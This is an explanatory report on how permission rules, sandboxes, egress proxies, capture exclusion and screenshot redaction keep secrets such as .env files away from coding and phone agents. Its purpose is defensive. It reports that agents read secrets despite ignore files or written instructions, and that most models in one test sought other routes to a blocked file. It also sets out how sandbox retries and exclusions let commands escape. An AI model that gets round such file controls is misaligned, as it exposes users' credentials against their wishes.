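In *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026), The Register tested whether an ignore file would stop Claude Code from reading secrets. It made a folder containing a `.env` file with sample secrets and a `.claudeignore` file listing `.env` and its variants. When asked to read `.env`, Claude Code version 2.1.12 did so. Listing the file in `.gitignore` did not stop it either. Claude printed the secrets and advised the user to make sure that `.env` was listed in `.gitignore`.

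A deny rule in the project's `settings.json` did work, and Claude reported that permission settings blocked the file. The Register also found bug reports from users who struggled with the syntax of such rules.

The journalists asked for the file outright, so the test shows that the harness did not refuse, but not how often an agent would open `.env` unprompted. One clear trial is nearly enough to show whether the harness refuses. The advice to use `.claudeignore` is more worrying, because a developer who followed it would have had a configuration file that looked fine but gave no protection. *Claude Code can consume, transmit, and compromise your .env files*, a first-person account from April 2026, shows that the advice was still circulating. Its author had heard `.claudeignore` suggested but believed the feature did not exist.

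By late November 2026, `.claudeignore` still had no effect, but Anthropic now said so in its documentation and told users to move the file's entries into deny rules. Anthropic has also widened what those rules cover since The Register's test. For example, since version 2.1.257 Claude Code has checked files that a command takes as redirected input, and since version 2.1.290 it has also checked pasted images and the directory listings a user attaches. In older versions, the rules cover less than the current documentation describes.

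A model can be wrong about the harness it runs in, though a newer one may well give the right answer about `.claudeignore`. A developer is better off repeating The Register's test with a dummy secret before trusting any of these controls with a real one.

### Permission rules

A permission rule is an allow, ask or deny rule that the harness checks before it runs a tool call. According to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the harness in Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. The model writes the tool call but plays no part in the check.

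Two kinds of deny rule matter for a secret in a file: shell rules, which match the text of a command, and `Read` rules, which match a path.

Before Claude Code compares a command with a rule, it splits chained commands into their parts, looks inside nested commands and strips some common wrappers, such as a program that sets a time limit on another. But it still compares text, and the same program can be started in many other ways. Anthropic writes that such a rule covers the form of the command Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program."

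A `Read` rule goes further. The harness tries to apply it to all the built-in tools that read or search files, and to open files that a connected editor shares with the model, though Anthropic describes this as best-effort. It also applies the rule to shell commands that it recognises as reading a named file. If the path is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), the harness checks both the link and its target. When a tool then opens the file, the harness confirms that the path still leads to the place it approved. This avoids relying only on the result of an earlier check, a practice that Saltzer and Schroeder viewed with suspicion.

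A `Read` rule doesn't block commands that read a file without naming it, such as a search through a whole folder, or programs that open files themselves. In the web shop, the first happens when the agent searches the project, and the second when it runs the tests. So with a `Read` rule for `.env` and no sandbox, the token could still reach the context without anyone trying to get round the rule.

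An agent may also be able to read a secret without the user's approval. Claude Code treats a built-in set of commands as read-only, including the usual ones for printing and searching files, and by default runs them without a prompt. A developer who wants a prompt before the agent prints `.env` has to add a rule. However, in Manual mode, Claude Code does prompt before running a process listing that could print programs' environment variables.

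The rule syntax is also easy to get wrong. In a `Read` rule, a path that starts with a single slash is relative to a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule, not to the top of the disk as it would be almost anywhere else on Linux or macOS. In a user's personal settings, a rule for `/secrets/**` protects a folder inside `~/.claude` and leaves the project's `secrets` folder readable. Claude Code also accepts rules that deny its search tool a particular path but never applies them to searches, so the user has to write a `Read` rule instead. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted, under the heading of psychological acceptability, that users who must translate what they want into a radically different specification language will make errors.

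Claude Code users can install extensions called mods. On a machine with neither centrally managed settings nor a Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses. Users choose to allow this when they install a mod, but those who install one for another purpose may not realise it.

Roy's study gives some idea of how much a careful set of rules misses. Roy listed fifteen ways a protected file's contents could reach the agent's context and worked out which controls blocked each one. The permission rules blocked three and the sandbox blocked nine, including two that both blocked. Neither blocked the remaining five: a build recipe that prints the file, the compiler in a mode that prints its input, the project's version history, an MCP server, and a hook (a script the harness runs at fixed points).

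These counts describe one configuration and don't measure how often an agent takes any of the routes. Roy tried only two of the fifteen and inferred the rest from the rules, the documentation and the way shells work. Some entries may be out of date, since the table treats redirected input as a gap in the permission rules and Anthropic now documents a check on it. The five uncovered routes are harder to dismiss because in each, the agent starts a program that the rules already permit, and that program reads the secret.

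Lists of forbidden commands also take work to maintain. Roy's grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks while protecting the same two paths. The last revision only corrected the rules for 15 commands that the list had blocked for the protected folder but not for the protected file. Roy contrasts this with type enforcement, a 1985 design in which a table lists what each program may do to each type of file, and anything not listed is forbidden.

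The rules also interrupt ordinary work. Roy's harness blocked 64 commands in seven weeks. Of these, 54 were chains in which only one part contained a forbidden word, so the harmless parts failed too. Roy classified only four of the 64 as attempts to access a protected file, though the true number may be higher.

### Which control covers which route

The table assumes the secret is in a file and the agent has a shell. "Readable" means the control does not stop the agent from reading the secret, though another control might.

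| Control | Listing | File-read tool | Shell command | Program run by a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a rules file (Anthropic, November 2026) | Up to the model | Up to the model | Up to the model | Readable |
| `.gitignore` in Docker's agent (Docker, undated) | Left out | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| `.agentsignore` (Docker, undated) | Left out | Refused | Readable | Readable |
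| `.cursorignore`, no sandbox (Cursor, September 2026) | Tool checks the list | Refused | Readable | Readable |
| `.cursorignore`, sandboxed command in a Git repository (*Clarification request*, May 2026) | Tool checks the list | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Shell deny rule in Claude Code (Anthropic, November 2026) | Readable | Readable | Refused if the text matches | Readable |
| `Read` deny rule in Claude Code, no sandbox (Anthropic, November 2026) | Best effort | Refused | Refused if the harness recognises the command and it names the file | Readable |

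Only the sandboxed version of `.cursorignore` stops a program started by a test from reading the secret, because the operating system blocks access. Claude Code can do something similar when the user turns on its sandbox, because it then merges the paths in its permission rules into the sandbox's configuration.

But in the web shop, blocking every program from reading `.env` would also block the tests, which need the payment token to run. Roy had the same problem with the compiler. A path rule only controls whether a program can open the file, so it can't distinguish a test that uses the token from one that later prints it. The developer can give the tests a token that works only on the payment company's test system, or use a secret broker to keep the real token out of the project.

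An agent that is denied access to `.env` may still be able to read the token in it. If somebody once committed the file, the token is also in the project's commit history, under a path that the access rule may not cover.

### The case for hiding

Saltzer and Schroeder called controls that stop only accidents mistake-prevention features. They acknowledged that such features can make any breach likely to be deliberate, but thought it wrong to claim that the features provide security. Preventing mistakes is quite valuable for agents, because they read secrets by accident during ordinary work.

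*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for computer-use agents, includes such a case. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and push the code to GitLab, a code-hosting site. While looking around, it printed the project's `.env` file, remarked that the AWS credentials in it were "not relevant", and carried on. A display filter on listings might have prevented that read, and file tools that refused to open the file would have made it even less likely. Neither would have prevented the failure that the benchmark recorded, which was that the agent pushed files containing a different key, written directly into the project's code.

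Agents also read secrets by accident through the shell, where hiding helps less. In *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets*, the blogger jankovd describes a routine task in which Claude searched a folder for the names of two secrets, and the results included their values. Even a `Read` deny rule would probably have missed this, because a search like that doesn't name the file it finds. Ignore files don't apply to environment variables, and in Dhuri's experiment one agent listed its variables and printed four companies' API keys, which Dhuri's harness had left there by mistake.

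Hiding files also keeps irrelevant material out of the agent's context. Cursor recommends ignoring large generated files, binary files and third-party code because they are rarely useful to the model. Opening a long file unnecessarily also adds to the cost of every later step.

Hiding a secret from an agent usually takes a few lines of text, but it can slow commands down if the operating system has to enforce those lines. A Cursor user in *Documentation feedback* reported waiting several minutes for a trivial sandboxed command in a large repository, and first blamed a wildcard in `.cursorignore`. A later test with several hundred thousand empty files was also slow, but did not clearly link the delay to the wildcard.

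Hiding works best for files that the agent doesn't need. When a task requires an ignored file, the agent may look for another way to read it. In *Security/Privacy issue* (January 2026), a Cursor user reported that five out of six models did this. The greater danger is false confidence, because a developer who believes that an ignore file blocks every read may leave a live payment token in `.env` when a test token would be enough.

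## How does an operating system refuse an agent access to a file?

To open a file for reading, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can refuse it. Shell commands, compilers and the libraries that a test loads all make the same request, so a limit in the kernel also covers the programs that permission rules miss.

### Opening a credentials file

Suppose the agent runs the web shop's tests in a sandbox, and a package loaded by the tests tries to read `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's cloud tools keep their keys. On Linux, the attempt goes like this:

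1. The package makes a system call (a request to the kernel) named `open`, giving the file's path and asking for read access.
2. The kernel follows the path folder by folder and checks whether the process may search each folder and read the file.
3. If the checks pass, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that the package uses in later calls to read the contents.
4. If a check fails, the kernel returns an error code. Without a descriptor, the package has nothing to read from.

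According to the Linux man page *access(2)*, the error code EACCES means that the process is not allowed the access it requested, or is not allowed to search one of the folders in the file's path. If a test prints this error, the agent can learn that the file is off limits, but not what it contains.

A file's permissions specify separately what its owner, its group and everyone else may do, so an agent running under the developer's account passes the kernel's ordinary permission check for nearly all of the developer's files. A sandbox either adds another check or changes what a file path resolves to for the agent's process.

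The operating system checks permission only when a process opens the file. The Linux man-pages' *open(2)* explains that a file descriptor keeps working after somebody deletes or replaces the file at that path. By default, the descriptor also stays open when the process starts running a different program. A harness therefore has to set up the sandbox before a command opens anything, and must not pass the command a credentials file that the harness has already opened.

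*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* (Wiesen, May 2026) explains that the operating system starts each of Codex's commands with reduced permissions, which every descendant process inherits. If the shell starts a test runner that loads a package, the package can't open anything the shell couldn't. So, unlike with a shell deny rule, nobody has to predict which program will try to read a protected file.

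### A separate user account

The oldest way to use these checks is to give the agent its own user account and make the credentials file readable only by the developer. The kernel then stops the agent, and any process it starts, from reading the file. The two accounts still share the kernel, the network and any file that all users may read. The drawback is that the developer has to work out which account may read which files, because the agent needs the project's files and the tests may need the secret.

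OpenAI uses separate accounts for Codex on Windows. Wiesen, an engineer there, first tried to block network access without them, but could not write a firewall rule that applied only to the agent's commands. The current design creates two local accounts and runs each command under one of them. The firewall blocks network access for one account but not the other.

By default, Windows doesn't let one user read another's profile folder, where documents and keys usually are. The new sandbox accounts were therefore fairly well blocked from reading the user's files at first. OpenAI deliberately removed that block by having the setup program give the accounts permission to read the user's profile. Codex's sandbox is meant to read whatever the user can, and without that permission even simple file reads would often have failed.

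### Bubblewrap and Seatbelt

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a tool that builds sandboxes out of namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of some part of the system. Bubblewrap always creates a new, empty mount namespace, which determines the files a process can see. The program that launches bubblewrap then specifies which of the computer's folders to make visible and whether they are read-only. If it leaves out `~/.aws`, a process inside can't open the credentials file because the path doesn't exist in the sandbox.

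Bubblewrap can also give the process a network namespace with no outside connection and a process namespace that hides programs running outside the sandbox. In the web shop, the process namespace would keep a sandboxed command from reading the payment token from the environment of a server running in another terminal. Programs that run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's are a traditional way to escape a sandbox, so Bubblewrap disables them.

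These mechanisms don't include a policy about secrets. Bubblewrap's developers write that the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments passed to bubblewrap." A harness can make the entire disk read-only, which prevents damage but leaves every credentials file readable. The developers also warn that anything placed in the sandbox may offer a way to gain privileges. They give the example of a socket, a channel to another program, that lets a sandboxed process run commands through a system service.

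On macOS, Seatbelt checks a process's operations against a written profile and leaves the folders where they are. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026) says that Codex runs commands through the macOS tool `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that matches the mode the user selected. Seatbelt follows any symbolic links and then checks the file's real location, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (November 2026).

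The two systems can apply the same rule differently. In July 2026, a Codex user could deny reads by pattern, such as every file ending in `.env`. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on Linux and Windows looks for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to limit how many folders deep it searches. A `.env` file below that depth would presumably stay readable, so an exact path is safer when the user knows where the secret is.

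### Containers and virtual machines

A container uses the same kind of Linux isolation but usually has its own system files. An agent inside can't open the developer's SSH keys unless someone mounts or copies them into the container. The University of Cambridge describes an ordinary container as a process that shares the host's kernel. A bug in that kernel can let a process escape the container, and this has happened.

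A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a process trying to escape would first have to break out of the virtualised hardware. Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine. According to Docker's *Isolation layers* (December 2026), the agent can use administrator privileges inside the microVM, since Docker relies on the virtual machine to contain it. The agent also has its own Docker Engine, the program that runs containers, so it can build and start containers without access to the host's Docker Engine.

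But the usual start command shares the current folder with the virtual machine. In the web shop, that folder contains `.env`, so the agent can read the payment token without escaping the virtual machine. Docker also offers a clone mode, in which the agent edits a private copy and Docker mounts the original repository read-only. The mount still includes files that Git ignores, and Docker warns that `.env` remains readable. A developer can instead create a sandbox with no host project in it, or keep secrets outside the project folder.

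A few other links to the host remain. By default, Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent, a program that holds SSH keys and signs with them on request, so a sandboxed process can log in with a key it can't read. Sandboxed processes can write text to the host's clipboard but not read it. Local MCP servers registered through Docker's gateway run on the host, outside the virtual machine. And if a shared folder contains a hard link (a second name for a stored file), the agent can read that file even when its other name is outside the folder.

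| Boundary | Kernel | Host files within reach | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Shared | Any that the account has permission to read | Shared, unless a firewall rule blocks the account |
| Bubblewrap | Shared | Folders that the launching program makes visible | Shared, unless the process gets its own network namespace |
| Seatbelt | Shared | Any that both the user's permissions and the profile allow | Whatever the profile allows |
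| Container | Shared | Folders mounted into the container | Depends on the container's settings |
| Docker's sandbox (December 2026) | Separate | The project folder in most set-ups, and a shared store of agent skills | Through a proxy on the host |

### Claude Code's sandbox in October 2026

In October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default, and turning it on confined only shell commands and the processes they started. By default, those commands could write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user had added, but they could read almost the whole computer. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had no built-in list of credentials to block. With these defaults, the sandbox would stop the package in the example from changing `~/.aws/credentials` but would let it read the keys.

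The user denies access to a path by adding it to the `denyRead` setting. Another setting, `allowRead`, restores access to part of a denied folder, so a project can deny the user's whole home folder and allow only its own folder. If the two settings overlap, the narrower path takes precedence. In May, Anthropic had documented a different rule, under which `allowRead` always took precedence, and the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* still described that rule at the end of August. If a project allows its own folder but denies the `.env` file inside, the agent can read `.env` under the older rule but not under the newer one.

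Claude Code's credentials setting can list files and environment variables. Claude Code blocks reads of the listed files and removes the listed variables before each sandboxed command runs. In the web shop, this would stop a command that prints its environment from showing the payment token, but tests that need the variable would fail. Any settings file can add a denial, and no other file can remove it. If the user turns off the sandbox's file limits but keeps its network limits, Claude Code stops blocking reads of the listed files but still removes the variables.

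Another setting blocks reads of the home folder and other places where users keep files, with some exceptions. It doesn't protect the shop's `.env`, because that file is in the working folder, which has to stay readable. The developer has to deny the file by name or move the token elsewhere.

Much of Claude Code runs outside this boundary. Anthropic lists:

- the built-in tools that read, edit and write files, and those that fetch and search the web
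- local MCP servers
- hooks and plugin monitors
- language servers
- helper commands, such as the one that supplies an API key or draws the status line
- processes started by mods

Permission rules control the built-in tools, but the other programs on the list run with the user's full access. The University of Vermont warns staff and students that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads.

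A path in `denyRead` blocks sandboxed commands but not Claude's own file-read tool. A `Read` deny rule blocks both, so it is the better choice for a file that neither should open. To restrict MCP servers and hooks as well, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its own sandbox runtime. The runtime is a separate package that applies the same bubblewrap or Seatbelt limits to a whole process.

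The sandbox can also fail to start, for example because bubblewrap is missing. By default, Claude Code then runs commands without a sandbox, as it always does on native Windows. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it quit instead. To check that the sandbox works, the user should ask Claude to run a test command, since commands the user types into Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

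### Retrying a command outside the sandbox

When a sandboxed command fails, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Anthropic documents this as a fallback for tools that don't work inside the sandbox. The retried command runs with the user's full access, so it can read a path that only the sandbox settings deny.

Approval of the retry depends on the permission mode. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user. In auto mode, a separate model evaluates the command, and in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the retry runs automatically. An existing allow rule can also approve the retry. A developer who added such a rule for the test command, to avoid being prompted every time, has therefore also allowed the tests to run outside the sandbox, probably without meaning to.

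An administrator can turn the retry off by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false in the company's managed settings, which developers can't override. Claude Code then ignores any request from the model to leave the sandbox. The administrator also has to switch the sandbox on and set `failIfUnavailable`, or commands may still run outside it.

Even then, some commands can run outside the sandbox, because Claude Code has a list of excluded commands. Under the administrator's policy, Claude Code ignores entries in a project's own files, so a downloaded repository can't exempt commands from the sandbox. But it still accepts entries from a developer's personal settings, and Anthropic provides no managed setting to lock the list.

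### How Codex differs

In June 2026, Codex's sandbox was on by default, limited writes to the project and temporary folders, and blocked network access for local commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the boundary covers Codex's built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts, so Codex has no gap like the one between Claude Code's file tools and its shell. If macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command. Like Claude Code, Codex can run a command outside the sandbox after approval.

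Codex's default limits on reading were no stricter than Claude Code's. In May 2026, Wiesen said that the default mode let Codex read files almost anywhere. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* told users that they could not yet prevent Codex from reading files, because the university had found, as of April, that Codex could read almost anything regardless of configuration.

By July, OpenAI had documented permission profiles, a beta feature that can deny reads. One example profile denies access to the entire disk, then allows access to the project and a minimal set of system folders that common tools need. This is much closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults than a list of forbidden files, since a secret that nobody thought to list stays unreadable. But the example also leaves the project writable, and therefore readable, so `.env` needs its own deny rule.

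Profiles don't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads contains an older setting, Codex normally uses that setting and ignores the profile. A developer could therefore write a correct rule for `.env` and get no protection from it. Duke tested earlier versions, so the result may no longer hold, but it is a good reason to test a profile on a dummy secret before relying on it. Codex makes this easy with a command that runs any program under its sandbox.

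OpenAI's cloud version of Codex avoids part of the problem by removing configured secrets before the agent starts. The secrets are available while the environment is being set up, for example to install private packages. This wouldn't help the web shop's tests, which need the payment token while the agent is working.

### Why reading limits need egress control

A developer who blocks access to secret files one by one will probably miss some. Egress control limits the network destinations a process may reach, so it can keep a malicious package from sending a missed secret to the package's author. Anthropic argues that file and network limits are each weak without the other, because an agent with open network access could send out SSH keys, and an agent with no file limits could change the system in ways that give it network access.

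A program on a cloud server can often also get secrets over the network, by requesting temporary credentials from a special local address. Claude Code's proxy refuses to connect to an allowed hostname that resolves only to such an address, but before version 2.1.284 it connected to whatever address the hostname resolved to.

Egress control doesn't stop a secret from reaching the model's provider. Anthropic says the files Claude reads go to Anthropic's servers or another configured provider, even in a sandbox. The only ways to prevent that are to limit what the agent can read or to redact secrets before the prompt is sent.

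To control egress on Linux, Claude Code runs a sandboxed command in a network namespace with no outside connection. It also runs a proxy, a program that relays connections, outside the sandbox. Environment variables direct ordinary tools to the proxy, which checks each hostname against a list of allowed hostnames that starts empty. A tool that ignores the variables can't connect to the outside.

OpenAI's first Windows sandbox relied on proxy variables alone to block network access. It pointed them at an address where nothing was listening, so that tools using them would fail to connect. But a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection, and Wiesen called the protection "only advisory". OpenAI therefore moved to separate accounts with firewall rules.

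By default, Claude Code's list of allowed hosts isn't strict. In Manual mode, the user can approve a new host when a command tries to connect to it. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, commands can connect to hosts outside the list unless the user or administrator has made the list strict. The list covers only sandboxed commands, so Claude's own web-fetching tool follows its permission rules instead.

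### What a hostname allowlist does not inspect

Encryption hides the contents of a web request from anyone relaying it. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks connections based on the hostname that the program supplies and, by default, does not decrypt the traffic. It can detect that a command is connecting to GitHub, but not whether the command is downloading a library or uploading a credentials file, or whose account it is using.

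The Nx malware published its stolen secrets in new GitHub repositories, so an allowlist that included GitHub probably would not have stopped it. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a domain broad enough to allow leaks. It also warns that a program may be able to name an allowed host and connect to a different one, because the proxy relies on the name the program gives it.

Docker's proxy decrypts web traffic. According to Docker, it reads the destination inside the request, applies the network policy and encrypts the request again with a certificate that the sandbox trusts. The proxy can therefore identify a request's destination more accurately, but it still needs a rule for telling a normal upload from a theft, since both may look like a small file going to a familiar service. Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic so that its proxy can replace placeholders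 with real credentials. Anthropic says this option doesn't add content filtering.

OpenAI notes that an allowed domain isn't necessarily trustworthy. Allowing only the few hosts a task needs still removes most of the places where a thief could receive data. For the web shop, those hosts might be the package registry and the payment company's test system. This works less well for an agent whose job involves browsing or publishing code.

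### A virtual .env file

A file can stay empty until someone approves a read. 1Password, a password manager, has a beta feature for Mac and Linux that puts a virtual `.env` file in the project folder. According to 1Password's documentation of July 2026, the file is a named pipe, a channel that looks like a file to programs. When a program opens it, 1Password asks the user for approval and then passes the values to the program without saving them to disk.

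In April 2026, a developer whose colleague had seen Claude read a `.env` file despite written instructions not to described choosing this feature. The developer also considered file permissions but worried that the application would lose access in testing and that running Claude under another account would be too restrictive. The developer planned to touch a hardware security key to approve requests for the virtual file when the tests or the application needed the secrets, and to refuse requests when Claude was only looking through the folder.

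The developer doubted that it would always be clear which process was asking. If Claude starts the application just as a request appears, the request may have come from either the application or the agent, and the user could approve the wrong one. The developer still considered this the best available balance between security and convenience.

According to 1Password's documentation, approval lasts until 1Password locks, and 1Password doesn't distinguish between the processes that read the file. So after the user approves one test run, the agent can read `.env` without another approval until 1Password locks. Locking it right after each test would shorten that period, but the tests could still print the token.

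With the virtual file, a copy of the project folder contains no secrets, Git can't commit them, and malware that searches the disk while 1Password is locked can't read them unless the user approves. But if two programs read the file at once, one may fail. Development tools that watch `.env` for changes can also mistake a read for a change and restart repeatedly. 1Password names Vite, a popular web tool, as one of them.

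### Broken builds and wider exceptions

Sandboxes interrupt ordinary work in ways that are hard to predict. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide lists many tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker doesn't work in it, and most database drivers can't connect because they ignore the proxy. On macOS, Git can't use SSH, and command-line tools for GitHub and Google's cloud may reject valid certificates.

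For several of these problems, the suggested fix is to exclude the command from the sandbox. An excluded command has the user's full access to files and the network. Anthropic warns that if the command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. If a tool needs only one more folder or host, adding that folder or host to the sandbox's settings is much safer than excluding the tool, though it takes longer to work out.

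Sometimes a developer has to loosen another protection to run the sandbox. On recent versions of Ubuntu, the default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap, while a command OpenAI suggested in June 2026 lifts the restriction for the whole machine. To run Claude Code's sandbox inside some containers, the user has to choose a weaker mode that exposes information about other processes.

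Network limits create the same pressure. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, has students turn on network access in Codex because package installations fail without it. The instructor also shows a personal Claude Code configuration that automatically approves every shell command except those blocked by about 20 deny rules, which are meant to prevent accidents. The instructor tells students not to start with these settings, and relies on pushing all important work to a repository and reviewing changes, which can reverse a bad edit but not the disclosure of a secret.

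Even so, working without a sandbox usually means more permission prompts, and people stop reading them. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite this approval fatigue as a reason to use a sandbox. A sandbox with a few narrow exceptions probably protects a developer better than a hundred prompts a day. However, it can weaken over time, because a broken build shows developers when an exception is missing, but no error tells them when one is no longer needed.

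A virtual machine reduces the need for exceptions, since the agent can install packages and run Docker inside it. But files that the agent changes in a shared folder can still harm the host. For example, the agent could add a Git hook, a script that runs on the host when the developer next commits and can access every file the developer can read. Docker advises developers to review such files as they would a contribution from a stranger, and notes that changes to hooks don't appear in `git diff`.

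## How can secrets be kept out of the screenshots an agent sees?

A sandbox can stop an agent's commands from opening `.env`, but if the web-shop developer has the file open in an editor, the next screenshot of the desktop still shows the payment token. Two methods can keep the token out of the image. In capture exclusion, an application marks its window for the operating system to leave out of screen captures. In redaction, software finds the sensitive parts of a screenshot and covers them before the model receives the image. Exclusion removes the whole window, so no software has to recognise the token. Redaction can cover one line and leave the rest of the window usable, but it fails if the software misses that line.

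### Capture exclusion on Windows and Android

On Windows, a program makes the request by calling a function on its own window. Microsoft's *SetWindowDisplayAffinity function (winuser.h)* lists two restrictive settings. `WDA_MONITOR` makes captures show the window with no content, while `WDA_EXCLUDEFROMCAPTURE`, available since Windows 10 version 2004, leaves the window out of captures entirely. A person at the monitor sees the window as usual with either setting. A computer-use agent would probably cope better with the empty window, because it can tell that something is there. If the window is missing from the screenshot, the agent may aim at a button behind it and click on the protected window instead.

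Android apps can set a similar flag, `FLAG_SECURE`, which keeps a window out of screenshots and off displays that Android doesn't treat as secure. The messaging app Signal lets users block screenshots on Android. Signal's *Screen Security* notes that this applies only to the user's own device, so the other person can still screenshot the conversation.

Windows accepts the call only from the program that owns the window, so the web-shop developer can't exclude an editor from screenshots unless the editor has an option for it.

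Microsoft says that the function, unlike a security feature, comes with "no guarantee" that it will strictly protect a window's content, for example if someone photographs the screen. The function covers a specific set of public Windows features for capturing the screen. A harness probably uses those features, so excluding a window should hide it from most agents that take screenshots. But exclusion doesn't normally stop a program from reading the window's text through the accessibility tree, which doesn't require a screenshot.

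### Signal's response to Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds and stores them in a searchable database. Recall captures whatever is on the screen, so it creates the same problem even though it isn't an agent. Microsoft withdrew it after a public outcry and brought it back a year later.

On 21 May 2025, Signal began blocking screenshots of its desktop app by default on Windows 11. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Microsoft had given developers no specific way to keep their apps out of Recall. Signal therefore used a flag meant for films and other copy-protected material, which blocks every screenshot program, including any the user might want. The post quotes Microsoft's assurance to developers that flagged content won't appear in Recall or any other screenshot application. Microsoft is less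 confident in its description of the window function.

According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall doesn't save private browsing in the main browsers, and users can exclude particular apps and websites. However, parts of an excluded website, such as embedded content or a background tab, can still appear in a snapshot. Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, as of June 2025, also describes an on-device filter for sensitive information that is on by default. In April 2026, Microsoft began letting companies apply their data-loss prevention rules to Recall snapshots, though an administrator has to turn this on (Microsoft, 2026).

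These filters limit what Recall stores, but other software may still be able to read the snapshots. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported in September 2026 that a researcher had accessed the data from an ordinary Windows login, which Microsoft described as intended behaviour. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* reported that by October Microsoft was testing a more limited alternative named Context Vault.

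Signal extended its screenshot blocking to phones in November 2026, this time because of AI agents. *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* (Whittaker, 2026) says the app will restrict the agents built into iOS 27, and those on Android versions where it can detect an assistant trying to read its screen. The post names Google's Gemini Intelligence and Apple's Siri AI. *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems to protect data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the block is on by default and that users can turn it off. Signal considers the fix incomplete and, according to *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* (Shanklin, 2026), wants a simple way for developers to opt out of having AI read their apps.

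### The cost to people who use accessibility software

An opt-out that applied only to AI would be especially useful to people with poor sight. Some magnifiers work by capturing part of the screen and enlarging it, so a setting that blocks all captures blocks them too. jlund warns that magnifiers and screen readers may not work correctly with Signal's protection on. Someone who depends on one may have to turn the protection off to read their own messages, and Recall or an agent can then capture those messages.

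Signal put the switch for screenshot blocking in its privacy settings and added a warning that the user has to confirm, so the blocking is easy to turn off but hard to turn off by accident. Blocking also inconveniences some users. TechRepublic's *Signal Blocks Windows 11 Recall* mentions people who want to archive their messages, and an agent can't help with a conversation it can't see. If an agent needs part of a window, the software has to decide which part to show.

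### How a redaction pipeline works

*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), published in June, describes a redaction layer for agents that operate phones through screenshots. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a beach photo to Bob. On the way to the right photo and the right contact, the agent passes through other people's messages and a gallery of family pictures. CAPED is designed to run on the phone and hide these before a screenshot goes to a remote model:

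1. Read the task. A small language model turns the instruction into a list of what the agent may need. Each entry names an app, a subject and a type, such as a person or an item. CAPED also replaces names in the instruction with labels such as `[PERSON_1]`. This has to happen locally because the instruction may itself be private.
2. Classify the screen. The app's identity and the page it has open determine what CAPED hides by default. It shows everything in a settings menu, hides pictures in a gallery, and hides both text and pictures in a list of chats.
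3. Detect the elements. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, locates the words. A second detector locates icons and images.
4. Decide what the task needs. Hidden text becomes visible if it names the subject or is close to it in meaning. For a hidden picture, a vision model checks whether it shows the subject or is a button for moving around the app.
5. Redraw the screenshot. CAPED covers the remaining private elements with solid blocks and replaces names with the labels from the first step. An agent told to message `[PERSON_1]` can then find `[PERSON_1]` on the screen.

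The agent must also be able to use the app, so CAPED treats very small images as buttons and leaves them visible. After drawing its blocks, it restores any label or button that should be visible but is covered by a neighbouring block.

If the agent tries to act on a covered area, CAPED can ask the user whether to reveal it. An approval lasts for that one action, after which CAPED covers the area again and logs the event. If the user refuses, the agent has to find another way. Shen and colleagues didn't test this feature with real users. In their experiments, reveal requests came up only a few times and were approved automatically, and they found no case where the feature clearly helped. An agent following planted instructions could also request a reveal, and their threat model excludes prompt injection.

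Another weakness is that CAPED shows everything on screens it has no rule for. It treats them as public because many are menus or set-up pages. A banking app without a rule would therefore appear in full. Hiding unknown screens would be safer but would probably block more tasks.

### CAPED's results

Shen and colleagues planted private facts in phone apps and gave an agent 28 tasks under five conditions. They assigned each fact a weight from 1 to 3, giving the highest weights to health, financial and legal facts. A separate model examined the screenshots from each run and listed the facts it could find. The leakage score is the total weight of the facts it found divided by the total weight of the planted facts that the task didn't require. If a run included three such facts with weights 1, 2 and 3, and the model found only the last, the score would be 0.5.

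| Condition | Tasks fully completed, of 28 | Average leakage in those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw screenshots | 24 | 0.766 |
| Names and other text replaced, pictures left alone | 24 | 0.752 |
| CAPED without checks on individual elements | 21 | 0.124 |
| CAPED without information about the task | 9 | 0.028 |
| Full CAPED | 25 | 0.268 |

Replacing only the text hardly helped, because much of the private information was in pictures and recommendations. In one shopping task, an agent looking for sunglasses also saw suggestions for pregnancy and baby products. The version without task information leaked least, but it hid so much that the agent usually couldn't finish the task. The comparison therefore counts only completed tasks, because an agent that fails on the first screen never reaches any private information.

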